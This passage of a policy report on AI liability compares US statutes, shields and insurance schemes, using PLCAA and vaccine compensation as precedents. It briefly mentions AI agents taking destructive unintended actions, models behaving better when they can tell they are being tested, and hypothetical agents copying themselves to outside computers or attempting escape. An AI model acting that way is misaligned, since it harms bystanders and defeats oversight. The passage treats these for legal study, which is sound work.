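| Colorado's act | To the extent of its relative fault | The victim bears the missing share, unless existing law makes the companies jointly liable |
| AI LEAD Act | If it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system | The deployer takes the place of an insolvent developer |
| Blackburn's draft | On the same two grounds | The companies are jointly liable if both contributed |
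| Future of Life Institute's bill | If the model was defective and the deployer's conduct was a proximate cause | Each liable company owes the whole recoverable loss |

The Future of Life Institute's bill is the best of the four for third parties because the victim does not have to work out which company is solvent or which one caused most of the harm. The EU directive makes liable companies jointly liable for much the same reason. The bill's main weakness is that it defines "deployer" to include ordinary users, as the AI LEAD Act does, so a court could make a careless individual liable for a loss that resulted mostly from a company's design.

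### How contracts move the loss

Whatever a court or statute decides, companies can shift the loss among themselves by contract. A developer's terms of service may limit what it owes its customers. For example, the consumer terms OpenAI introduced in December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user had paid in the past year. A contract can also include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's liability.

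A contract can require either the developer or the deployer to indemnify the other. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Those promises helped to sell the models, but they did not cover harms such as injuries or deleted databases. For those, the customer often indemnifies the developer. The Future of Life Institute claims that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto deployers that have little ability to test a model or make it safer. The institute is campaigning for tougher rules, but its claim is plausible for small deployers, which usually have to accept a developer's standard terms, whereas a large bank can negotiate.

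Suppose the deployer in the warehouse example had agreed to indemnify the developer for any claim by an outsider. If everyone can pay, the deployer bears $8.0m instead of $5.0m and the developer bears nothing. If the deployer has only $2m and the user has nothing, the victim can still collect $9.5m from the developer under joint and several liability. Despite the indemnity, the developer then recovers only the $2m the deployer has and bears the other $7.5m.

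A limit on liability can hurt a deployer in the same way. Suppose the victim collects the whole $9.5m from the deployer, which would normally recover $3.0m from the developer and $1.5m from the user. If the deployer's contract with the developer limits every claim against the developer, including claims for contribution, to $100,000, the deployer recovers $1.6m in total and bears $7.9m. Bargaining can therefore change which company has a financial reason to spend on safety, even when the jury's percentages stay the same.

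The four approaches restrict these contracts in different ways. Colorado's act voids indemnities between developers and deployers that cover a company's own discriminatory conduct, so neither can shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The companies may still buy insurance. The Future of Life Institute's bill bans only indemnities that protect a frontier developer, so a developer could still promise to protect its customers. That seems a better rule where the deployer is the weaker party. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, but a court would have to decide whether an indemnity from a deployer counts as one.

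A contract normally binds only the parties who agreed to it. The car rental businesses never accepted Anthropic's or Cursor's terms, so those terms could not limit their claims against either company. But the businesses' own contracts with PocketOS might limit what PocketOS owed them. An indemnity determines which company finally bears a loss, but it does not stop an outsider from suing the company it protects.

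The line between a third party and a user is less clear when almost everyone has an account with a large technology company. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffery Battle alleged that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing search had confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. He would have been harmed even if he had never used a Microsoft product. But he had accepted terms of service that required arbitration, so in October 2024 a federal court in Maryland paused his lawsuit so an arbitrator could hear the dispute.

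## Deciding whether to give developers a statutory shield

A contract limits only what the companies that signed it owe each other, so removing a stranger's right to sue takes a statute. A statutory shield is a law that bars or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants. Section 230 partially shields websites, and some lawmakers want a shield for AI developers. The closest precedent for a shield covering harm by criminal users is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA), which protects the US firearm industry.

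### Why Congress protected gun companies

Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and about 30 other cities and counties sued gun companies to recover the public costs of shootings. Some argued that the companies left out safety features, and others argued that they supplied dealers who sold to criminals. Most of these suits failed, but they were expensive to defend.

Congress gave its reasons for stopping lawsuits against gun companies in section 7901 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It found that the companies should not be liable when criminals misuse guns that "function as designed and intended". It called such liability an abuse of the legal system and a threat to a constitutional right, and worried that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" would expand the law. It noted that federal, state and local laws already regulated guns heavily.

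Section 7902 bars anyone from bringing a "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court, and it required courts to dismiss pending ones immediately. *Is Your Lawsuit a Qualified Civil Liability Action*, a guide by the gun-control group Everytown's lawyers, explains that most of the act's effect depends on how section 7903 defines that phrase. The U.S. Code defines such an action as a proceeding against a manufacturer, seller or trade association for harm that results from "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition by the plaintiff or a third party. The definition covers claims for damages, fines and court orders, whether individuals or governments bring them. Unlawful misuse means breaking a law about how people use the product, so the act doesn't affect a suit over an accident in which nobody broke the law.

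The act has six exceptions.

| Exception | Suits it allows |
|---|---|
| Criminal transfer | Against someone convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a serious crime |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se | Against a seller that supplied someone it should have known was dangerous, or whose breach of a safety law counts as carelessness |
| Knowing violation | Against a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm |
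| Contract or warranty | Over a broken promise made in the sale |
| Product defect | For death, injury or property damage resulting directly from a defect, if the use was intended or reasonably foreseeable |
| Federal enforcement | By the US Attorney General, under federal gun laws |

The product-defect exception does not apply when someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act, because courts must treat that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the harm. A victim can sue over a pistol that fires when dropped, but not over a missing safety feature that would have stopped a criminal shot. In ordinary tort law, a foreseeable crime does not always excuse a careless defendant, as *Kush* showed.

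The limit also covers crimes in which the shooter meant no harm. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old boy took the magazine out of his father's pistol and, thinking the pistol was empty, pulled the trigger. The round left in the chamber killed his friend. The friend's parents argued that the pistol should have had a device that stops it firing without a magazine. Illinois' highest court held that PLCAA barred their claim because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter.

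### How courts have read the exceptions

Most of the major cases concern the exception for knowing violations. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the estates of nine people killed in the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the companies that made and sold the rifle. The gunman's mother had bought it legally. The estates first claimed negligent entrustment, arguing that nobody should sell such a rifle to civilians. According to the opinion on Case.law, the trial judge held that this argument did not fit the tort, and the claim also failed on appeal. A manufacturer that sells through distributors usually knows nothing about the eventual shooter.

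The estates' second argument was that the companies had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by marketing the rifle for "offensive, military-style missions", according to Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). The Supreme Court of Connecticut (2019) let this claim proceed by four votes to three, holding that a general consumer law can still apply to the marketing of guns. The dissent would have limited the exception to laws specifically about selling and marketing firearms. The disagreement matters because every state has a general consumer law. Two federal appeals courts had earlier refused to let plaintiffs rely on general nuisance and negligence statutes. The manufacturer, Remington, went bankrupt, and its insurers settled for $73m in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman.

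In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels. The exception covers companies that aid and abet illegal sales, and Mexico alleged that the manufacturers had helped dealers who sold to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). As in *Taamneh*, general knowledge that some customers were criminals was not enough.

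The court did not decide whether *Soto* was right about general consumer laws. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* and the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* come from quite different political directions, but both stress that the ruling leaves room for other suits. Justice Jackson thought Mexico's main mistake was failing to identify any specific violation. She thought Mexico was criticising practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit", according to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico’s suit*.

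The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) shields gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, with an exception for harm caused by a company's knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns. In 2021 New York passed a law written to fit this exception. It requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products away from criminals, and forbids them to knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. California, New Jersey, Illinois and several other states have passed similar laws. In July 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge to New York's law as a whole, although a company can still argue that PLCAA protects it in a particular case.

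These laws have turned a broad federal shield into one that states can partly remove. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would restore much of the protection. It would widen the immunity by changing PLCAA's definitions, and it would require courts to dismiss pending suits that fall within it.

### Whether the shield made guns less safe

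There is little evidence of how PLCAA affected safety. The act took effect nationwide at once, so researchers have no unaffected states to compare. Accidental gun deaths were falling before the act passed in 2005 and continued to fall for years afterwards. Guns are exempt from federal consumer product safety rules, so courts were one of the few bodies that could have pressed manufacturers to change their designs.

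In 1991 the US General Accounting Office estimated that two gun features, a child-proof safety and an indicator showing when a gun is loaded, could prevent about 31% of accidental shooting deaths. It did not estimate how many manufacturers would have added them if victims could sue more freely.

Lawsuits seem able to change what gun companies do. In 2000, facing suits from many cities, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to fit its guns with locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and supervise its dealers more closely. But gun owners boycotted the company, and much of the agreement was never carried out.

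Chicago, Detroit and Gary combined lawsuits against gun dealers with undercover police operations. Webster and colleagues reported in 2006 that the flow of new guns to criminals then fell by about 46% in Chicago and declined gradually in Detroit, but didn't change significantly in Gary. The study can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the police work, and it concerned dealers' sales rather than manufacturers' designs.

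A more recent example is closer to the problem of modified AI models. Chicago sued Glock in 2024 because criminals can fit a cheap, coin-sized device to its pistols to make them fully automatic. In late 2025 Glock began replacing most of its pistols with redesigned ones, but California had just banned sales of pistols that are easy to convert, so the lawsuits may not have caused the change. This evidence doesn't show how many injuries PLCAA has caused, if any, but it gives some reason to think that the possibility of being sued affects manufacturers' choices.

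### The same clauses applied to an AI model

If Congress copied the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) and replaced "firearm" with "AI model", the new act would bar many suits over users' crimes but few over harm that a model caused when no user committed a crime.

| Suit | Would the act bar it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State University victims against OpenAI | Probably, but the defect exception is unclear | A user committed murder |
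| St. Clair against xAI over altered photographs | Probably, if making or sharing the images was a crime | Users broke the law with the model |
| Jane Doe against OpenAI over stalking | Perhaps not | Alleged warnings could support negligent entrustment |
| *Raine* | No | Suicide is not a crime |
| Car rental businesses in the PocketOS case | No | Nobody unlawfully misused the agent |
| Hugging Face against OpenAI | Probably not | No outsider misused the model |

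The Florida case shows how hard the defect exception would be to adapt to AI, because small changes in wording could decide whether developers had any liability for failing to notice violent users. When someone murders a person with a gun, firing it is the crime, but asking a chatbot when a building is busiest is not a crime, even if the user later attacks the building. If "discharge of the product" became "output of the model", the widow could argue that no criminal act had caused the output, and her design claim might survive. If lawmakers instead wrote that any later crime is the sole proximate cause, her claim would fail even if ChatGPT's safeguards had been terrible.

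The act could also treat victims of the same chatbot very differently. In the Soelberg cases, the chatbot's user killed his mother and then himself. Killing her was a crime, so the act would probably bar her estate's claim unless an exception applied. His estate might still be able to sue because his suicide was not a crime, which would be a strange result given that he killed her.

Negligent entrustment would be a larger exception for AI than for guns, because a shop hands over a gun once, while a developer that hosts a chatbot decides whether to supply each new answer. If the developer has received credible warnings about a user and lets him continue, a court could treat every later answer as a new entrustment. This could help Jane Doe, who alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings about her stalker. It would help the Florida victims less, because nobody at the company is alleged to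 have read the gunman's chats, although a court could still ask whether the company should have known he was dangerous.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) would mostly not cover an AI agent's unintended actions. Its shield requires misuse by the plaintiff or a third party, and an agent is not a person. OpenAI could not easily call its own evaluation a third party's misuse. PLCAA also covers only products shipped or transported in interstate or foreign commerce, and it would be hard to describe an unreleased model running on its developer's servers that way.

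The comparison with guns is reasonable in some respects. General-purpose models are lawful products with many good uses, and most users never commit a crime with one. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is more to blame than the chatbot's developer, which cannot investigate every customer who asks for help with an email.

The comparison with gun makers is flawed because a gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it. A developer that hosts its model can read or automatically scan requests, refuse some, suspend an account and fix a flaw for everyone overnight. Unlike a gun, an AI agent can also choose a harmful way to pursue a harmless goal. Congress shielded gun companies when their guns worked "as designed and intended", but developers neither design nor intend much of what their models do. Congress also relied partly on the regulation that gun companies already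 faced, while AI developers face few binding federal safety rules.

Open-weight models are more like guns, because their developers cannot monitor users or recall copies. That supports giving developers some protection against suits over what happens after release. But it also makes their work before release more important, because they cannot correct it later.

### The Illinois bill

The best-known proposal for an AI shield, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), is quite different from PLCAA. It would protect developers of frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or over $100m of computing to train. It would cover only "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical,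 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it met these conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report summarising its risk assessments when it released the model.

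The protocol has to describe testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and security, but only in a "high-level summary", and the developer decides how strict each of these is. The developer can redact trade secrets and proprietary information. It doesn't need a new protocol or report for a model if it sees no material difference in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow certain EU requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to test its models, though the agency would not have to find them safe.

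About six months before SB 3444 appeared, OpenAI asked California's governor to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state rules, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). That would reduce duplicated paperwork. SB 3444 went much further by making the same kind of compliance a defence against victims' claims.

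The bill would have had some perverse effects. A careless developer could face ordinary lawsuits if its agent injured 99 people but owe nothing if the agent injured 100. The shield would also have covered a $2bn cyberattack by an agent acting alone, but not the same attack directed by a human hacker. Unlike PLCAA, which protects companies from liability for other people's crimes, SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for the conduct of their own models, where they have the most control and alignment matters most.

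*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very weak requirements. Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally.

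Anthropic instead backed the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required large developers and chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection, and set up a way to report incidents to the attorney general. Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

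In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor" and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's main purpose, or with its sponsor's earlier description of it as an OpenAI initiative. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote.

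SB 3261 did not become law in its original form either. Its sponsor switched to SB 315, a negotiated bill without the extra child protection rules, according to Capitol News Illinois. The outlet also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have no established national standards to apply.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 7 July. It takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 developers with more than $500m in annual revenue will need an independent audit each year. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties are tiny compared with the harm from a $1bn disaster, so ordinary tort law remains a much larger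 financial threat to developers.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower shield, now before Congress, in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, covers errors an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The reasoning is that professionals can check the tool's work and already owe their clients a duty of care.

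To qualify, a developer must publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, tests, uses and limits. It must also publish the model specification, which is the set of instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the system prompt, any guiding document used in training and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer must give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction.

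A developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers an important new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses immunity for that harm. The shield does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would override state law where it applies.

These conditions are much better than those in SB 3444. Outsiders could compare a model's behaviour with its published specification, and a developer could not hide a safety problem by calling it a trade secret. Publishing the specification might also help researchers find alignment failures. But a developer could qualify for the shield even if its model often did not follow the specification, as long as the developer disclosed the problem.

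The bill could also leave an innocent client with no one to sue. Suppose an AI product recommends the wrong drug dose, and a doctor carefully follows the advice and injures the patient. If any competent doctor would have relied on the advice, the doctor was not negligent. If the developer has met the disclosure conditions, it is immune unless it was reckless. The patient, who may not have known that the doctor was using AI, would bear the whole loss.

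The RISE Act of 2025 defines an error partly by whether a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm, so the shield would cover even errors that careful work might have prevented. The bill also treats any company that sells an AI product under its own name as a developer, so deployers could qualify too. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

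### Replacing lawsuits with a fund

In the early 1980s, parents sued over injuries they blamed on the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the vaccine's three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986, Congress limited suits against vaccine makers and created a fund for the injured. A tax on vaccines now pays for the fund, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

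A family must first claim from the fund and does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the vaccine is presumed to be the cause. Other claimants have to prove causation. The fund has paid more than $5bn, with compensation for pain and suffering capped at $250,000. A claimant who rejects the fund's decision may still sue the manufacturer over some kinds of fault. But in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the law bars claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs as science advanced.

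The vaccine compensation program is fairer than PLCAA because victims receive something in return for losing their right to sue, but it would be difficult to copy for AI. Regulators examine each vaccine before anyone can sell it, and doctors know roughly which injuries to look for. Nobody could write a reliable table of the injuries that a general-purpose agent might cause. Careful and careless developers would also pay the same flat tax, so it would compensate victims without giving developers a reason to spend more on alignment, unless the government could adjust the tax to each model's risk.

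### What a shield would have to require

One reason to give AI developers a shield is that a single disaster could ruin even a careful company. The vaccine case shows that fear of liability can drive useful products off the market, and small developers of open models may be especially exposed. But bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, and a shield against all liability would protect the largest developers from losses they could afford.

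The findings in Lummis's bill also state that unclear liability discourages professionals from adopting useful tools. That seems plausible, since a hospital cannot easily price a risk that courts have not defined. But a law could make liability clear without removing it, for example by stating which company pays for which kind of error.

The argument that users are better placed than developers to prevent harm is persuasive when the user is a doctor with the patient's records. It is much weaker when the user is a criminal and the victim is a stranger, because a lawsuit may not deter the criminal and the developer can often block the request.

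The main argument against a shield is that it gives developers no financial reason to do more than its conditions require. In the earlier invented example, $1.2m of alignment work prevented $2m of expected harm each year. If a developer could get full immunity with $0.1m of reports, it would save $1.2m by skipping the alignment work. Negligence has a similar weakness, but courts can raise the standard of care after each new accident, while a statute's conditions stay the same until lawmakers change them.

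A better shield would limit the developer's liability instead of ending it. In our example, alignment work reduces the yearly chance of a $100m loss by 2 percentage points, which lowers expected losses by $2m a year. If the developer had to pay a fixed share of each loss, the work would be worth its $1.2m cost to the developer only if that share were more than 60%. If damages were capped instead, the cap would have to be above $60m. A $10m cap would reduce the developer's saving to $0.2m. The thresholds would differ in other cases, but a token payment would not give the developer enough reason to do the work.

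The SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law, uses a cap of this kind. It creates a special federal claim for losses from terrorist attacks in which approved anti-terrorism technology was in use. The government reviews each technology before approving it. The seller must carry insurance, and its liability cannot exceed the required coverage. The review makes this a more useful model for AI than SB 3444, under which developers would largely set their own standards.

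A shield would reward alignment only if it depended on how models behave, not just on whether their developers have published documents. Independent testers should examine each major version with its filters off as well as on, because otherwise a developer could qualify by adding filters to a badly aligned model. They should keep some tests secret and make the tests harder as methods improve. Even then, a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, so a developer should keep its protection only if it also monitors real use, reports serious incidents and fixes known problems quickly.

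The shield should cover only crimes by users who defeat reasonable safeguards. It should exclude harm by the developer's own agents and cases where a model harms someone without any user's wrongdoing, because liability in those cases gives the developer the most direct reason to improve the model. The developer should have to prove that it met the conditions for protection, since it holds the records. It should also lose protection if it hid a bad test result, but not for finding one, because that would give developers a reason not to test.

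Lawmakers could reasonably offer developers less protection than a cap. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence. Lawmakers could keep that approach and let developers cite good independent test results in their defence, while juries could still find that a developer should have done more. Developers would have less certainty, but lawmakers would not have to identify every useful precaution in advance.

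If lawmakers choose a cap, they also have to decide who bears the loss above it. The vaccine law compensates victims through a tax-funded scheme, and the federal nuclear liability act makes reactor operators share the cost of a large accident. Without something similar, victims would bear the loss above the cap themselves.

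## Making sure the liable party can pay

A victim cannot collect more than a company's assets and insurance will cover, so every company's liability is capped in practice, even if no legislature sets a cap. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. This is bad for victims, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that it also changes what the company does before any accident.

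In the model described earlier, a company under strict liability chooses the level of care that minimises x + p(x)H. If its assets A are smaller than the harm H, it can lose only A in an accident, so it minimises x + p(x)A instead and spends less on care.

In the invented example of a $100m accident, $1.2m of alignment work lowers the yearly chance of harm from 4% to 2%. A developer with $50m does not do the work, because it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $1.0m. The table compares strict liability with a negligence rule under which a developer that did the work owes nothing.

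| Developer's assets | Strict liability: saving from the work | Negligence: saving from the work | Does it spend $1.2m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $0.4m | $0.8m | Under neither rule |
| $50m | $1.0m | $2.0m | Only under negligence |
| $100m | $2.0m | $4.0m | Under both rules |

Negligence does better in the middle row, as in Ramakrishnan's $5bn example, but only if a court notices that the developer skipped the work. The table also assumes that a careless developer pays for every accident, including those that better alignment would not have prevented. If courts require proof of causation, the saving falls to $1.0m and the developer skips the work under negligence too.

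Shavell (2005) adds that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often. Suppose the $50m developer can earn $3m a year from an agent that causes $4m of expected harm. Its expected liability is only $2m, so it runs the agent, although society loses $1m.

The largest developers could easily pay $100m, but their ability to pay is also limited. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills one million people. At $10m per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company with $500bn in assets and insurance could pay only 5% of that, so it would have no financial reason to consider the rest. If a disaster killed everyone or destroyed the courts, nobody could collect anything. Fear of damages would therefore give the company's managers no reason to prevent such a disaster, though they would have other reasons.

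### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing the next day blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

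Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. The company spent $56.1m on computing and $19.7m on staff in the first eight months of 2026, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3m a month. By August it was losing $8m to $9m a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company cited legal costs in its filings as a contributing factor, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

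Character.AI listed assets of between $50m and $100m, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50m. A single verdict the size of the $129m compensatory award in *Benavides* would have exceeded the company's total assets.

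A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. They must also file their claims by a deadline, which is a problem for families who have not yet connected an injury with the chatbot. Any liability insurance the company holds could still pay them. The five families who settled in January are better off if they have already been paid, but an unpaid settlement would normally be another unsecured debt. The companies did not disclose the settlement terms (Fortune, 2026).

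Victims will probably be unable to pursue claims against whoever takes over the app. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chosen buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed a contract requiring the court to find that it has no liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale closes. Chat histories will move to the buyer, so plaintiffs may need a court order to preserve them as evidence.

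*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32m and that Disney agreed to pay another $20m, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7m of the Smirks and Pangs bid was in cash. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

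Google is therefore a valuable defendant for anyone still suing. In 2024 it rehired Character.AI's founders in a deal worth about $2.7bn, which led plaintiffs to sue Google as well, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. Much of that money reportedly went to the startup's investors, less than three months before Garcia sued. Nobody has shown that the deal was meant to avoid claims, but it shows how a company can distribute its value before victims reach court. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) prevents the bankruptcy from releasing Google from liability without the victims' consent.

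A company with limited assets may still respond to pressure. After the lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It also faced pressure from regulators and bad publicity then, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed.

### Compulsory insurance and proof of assets

A government could require developers to prove, before they release a model, that they can pay damages. In the example, the minimum amount they must be able to pay, like the damages cap discussed earlier, would have to exceed $60m. But the rule would shut out small developers, including some whose models are worth more than the harm they cause. It would also have to require developers to set the money aside for victims, because a company could otherwise pledge its assets to a lender, who would be paid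 first.

Compulsory insurance is easier on small companies, since they pay a premium instead of holding the full amount. Suppose the $50m developer must buy $100m of cover. If the insurer can check whether the developer does the alignment work, and sets the premium equal to the expected harm, the premium is $2.0m with the work and $4.0m without it. The developer saves $2.0m by spending $1.2m, so it does the work. It has the same incentive as a company that could pay in full.

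If the insurer cannot check whether the developer has done the safety work, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by doing it. Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. Here that part would have to exceed $60m, which is more than the developer has. Compulsory insurance would then guarantee that victims get paid but leave the developer with less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

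Lawmakers also have to choose how much cover to require. Weil favours requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk. This is sensible because a customer service chatbot and a model that can attack power grids do not need the same cover. But fixed amounts tend to become outdated. The federal minimum for most American freight trucks has been $750,000 since the 1980s. If no insurer will sell the required cover, the requirement becomes a ban on releasing the model. A ban may be justified for some models, but lawmakers should decide that openly rather than leave it to insurers.

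### Parent companies and investors

Shareholders, including parent companies, normally lose only what they invested in a company, even if it causes far more harm. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent is not liable merely because it controls a subsidiary, although it can be liable for what it does itself or if it misuses the subsidiary's separate legal form. A wealthy developer could therefore limit its liability by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

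The simplest remedy is to make parent companies liable for their AI subsidiaries' torts. If a company worth $10bn owned the $50m developer, the parent would stand to lose the full $100m and would have a reason to make the developer do the alignment work. This does not help with independent startups, which have investors but no parent company.

The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a broader rule in 1991, under which shareholders would cover the unpaid part of a tort judgment in proportion to their holdings. If the developer caused $100m of harm and could pay only half, an investor with a 20% stake would owe $10m. Investors would then want to know about a startup's alignment work before funding it. But victims would have to collect from many people, some of them abroad, and cautious investors might sell their shares to buyers with few assets. Limiting the rule to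 parent companies and investors with real control would avoid most of these problems, and such investors are also best placed to change what the company does.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

None of these remedies works for a disaster larger than any company, investor or insurer could pay for. Besides strict liability, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for the risk of such a disaster. These damages would be due even without the malice or recklessness that current law usually requires.

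Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, so its expected harm is $1bn. It also has a 10% chance of causing a $20m accident that reveals the same underlying fault, for instance an agent that copies itself to outside computers but gets caught. The court would calculate punitive damages as follows:

$1bn ÷ 10% = $10bn.

A developer with a 10% chance of owing $10bn in punitive damages has an expected cost of $1bn, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. If better alignment halved the chances of both the damages and the catastrophe, the developer would save $500m in expected damages. It would therefore have a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk, even though nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe itself.

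The developer might instead prevent the small accident without reducing the chance of the large one. A filter that catches clumsy escape attempts could cut the chance of the small accident from 10% to 5%, which would also save the developer $500m unless the court noticed and raised the damages to $20bn. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead companies to eliminate these warning accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. Weil would therefore make the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. This is right in theory, but a court would have to know how a particular safety measure affects the chance of an event that has never happened.

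Even the simpler calculation depends on the chance of disaster, which experts dispute. If that chance is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the damages fall from $10bn to $100m. Jurors would have to choose between expert witnesses whose estimates differed a hundredfold, with little evidence to test either.

The US Constitution is an even greater obstacle. The punitive damages in this example are 500 times the compensatory damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down an award with that ratio. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten times the compensatory damages or more would be constitutional. If the limit were nine times the compensatory damages, the developer would owe $180m in punitive damages, less than 2% of what Weil's method requires.

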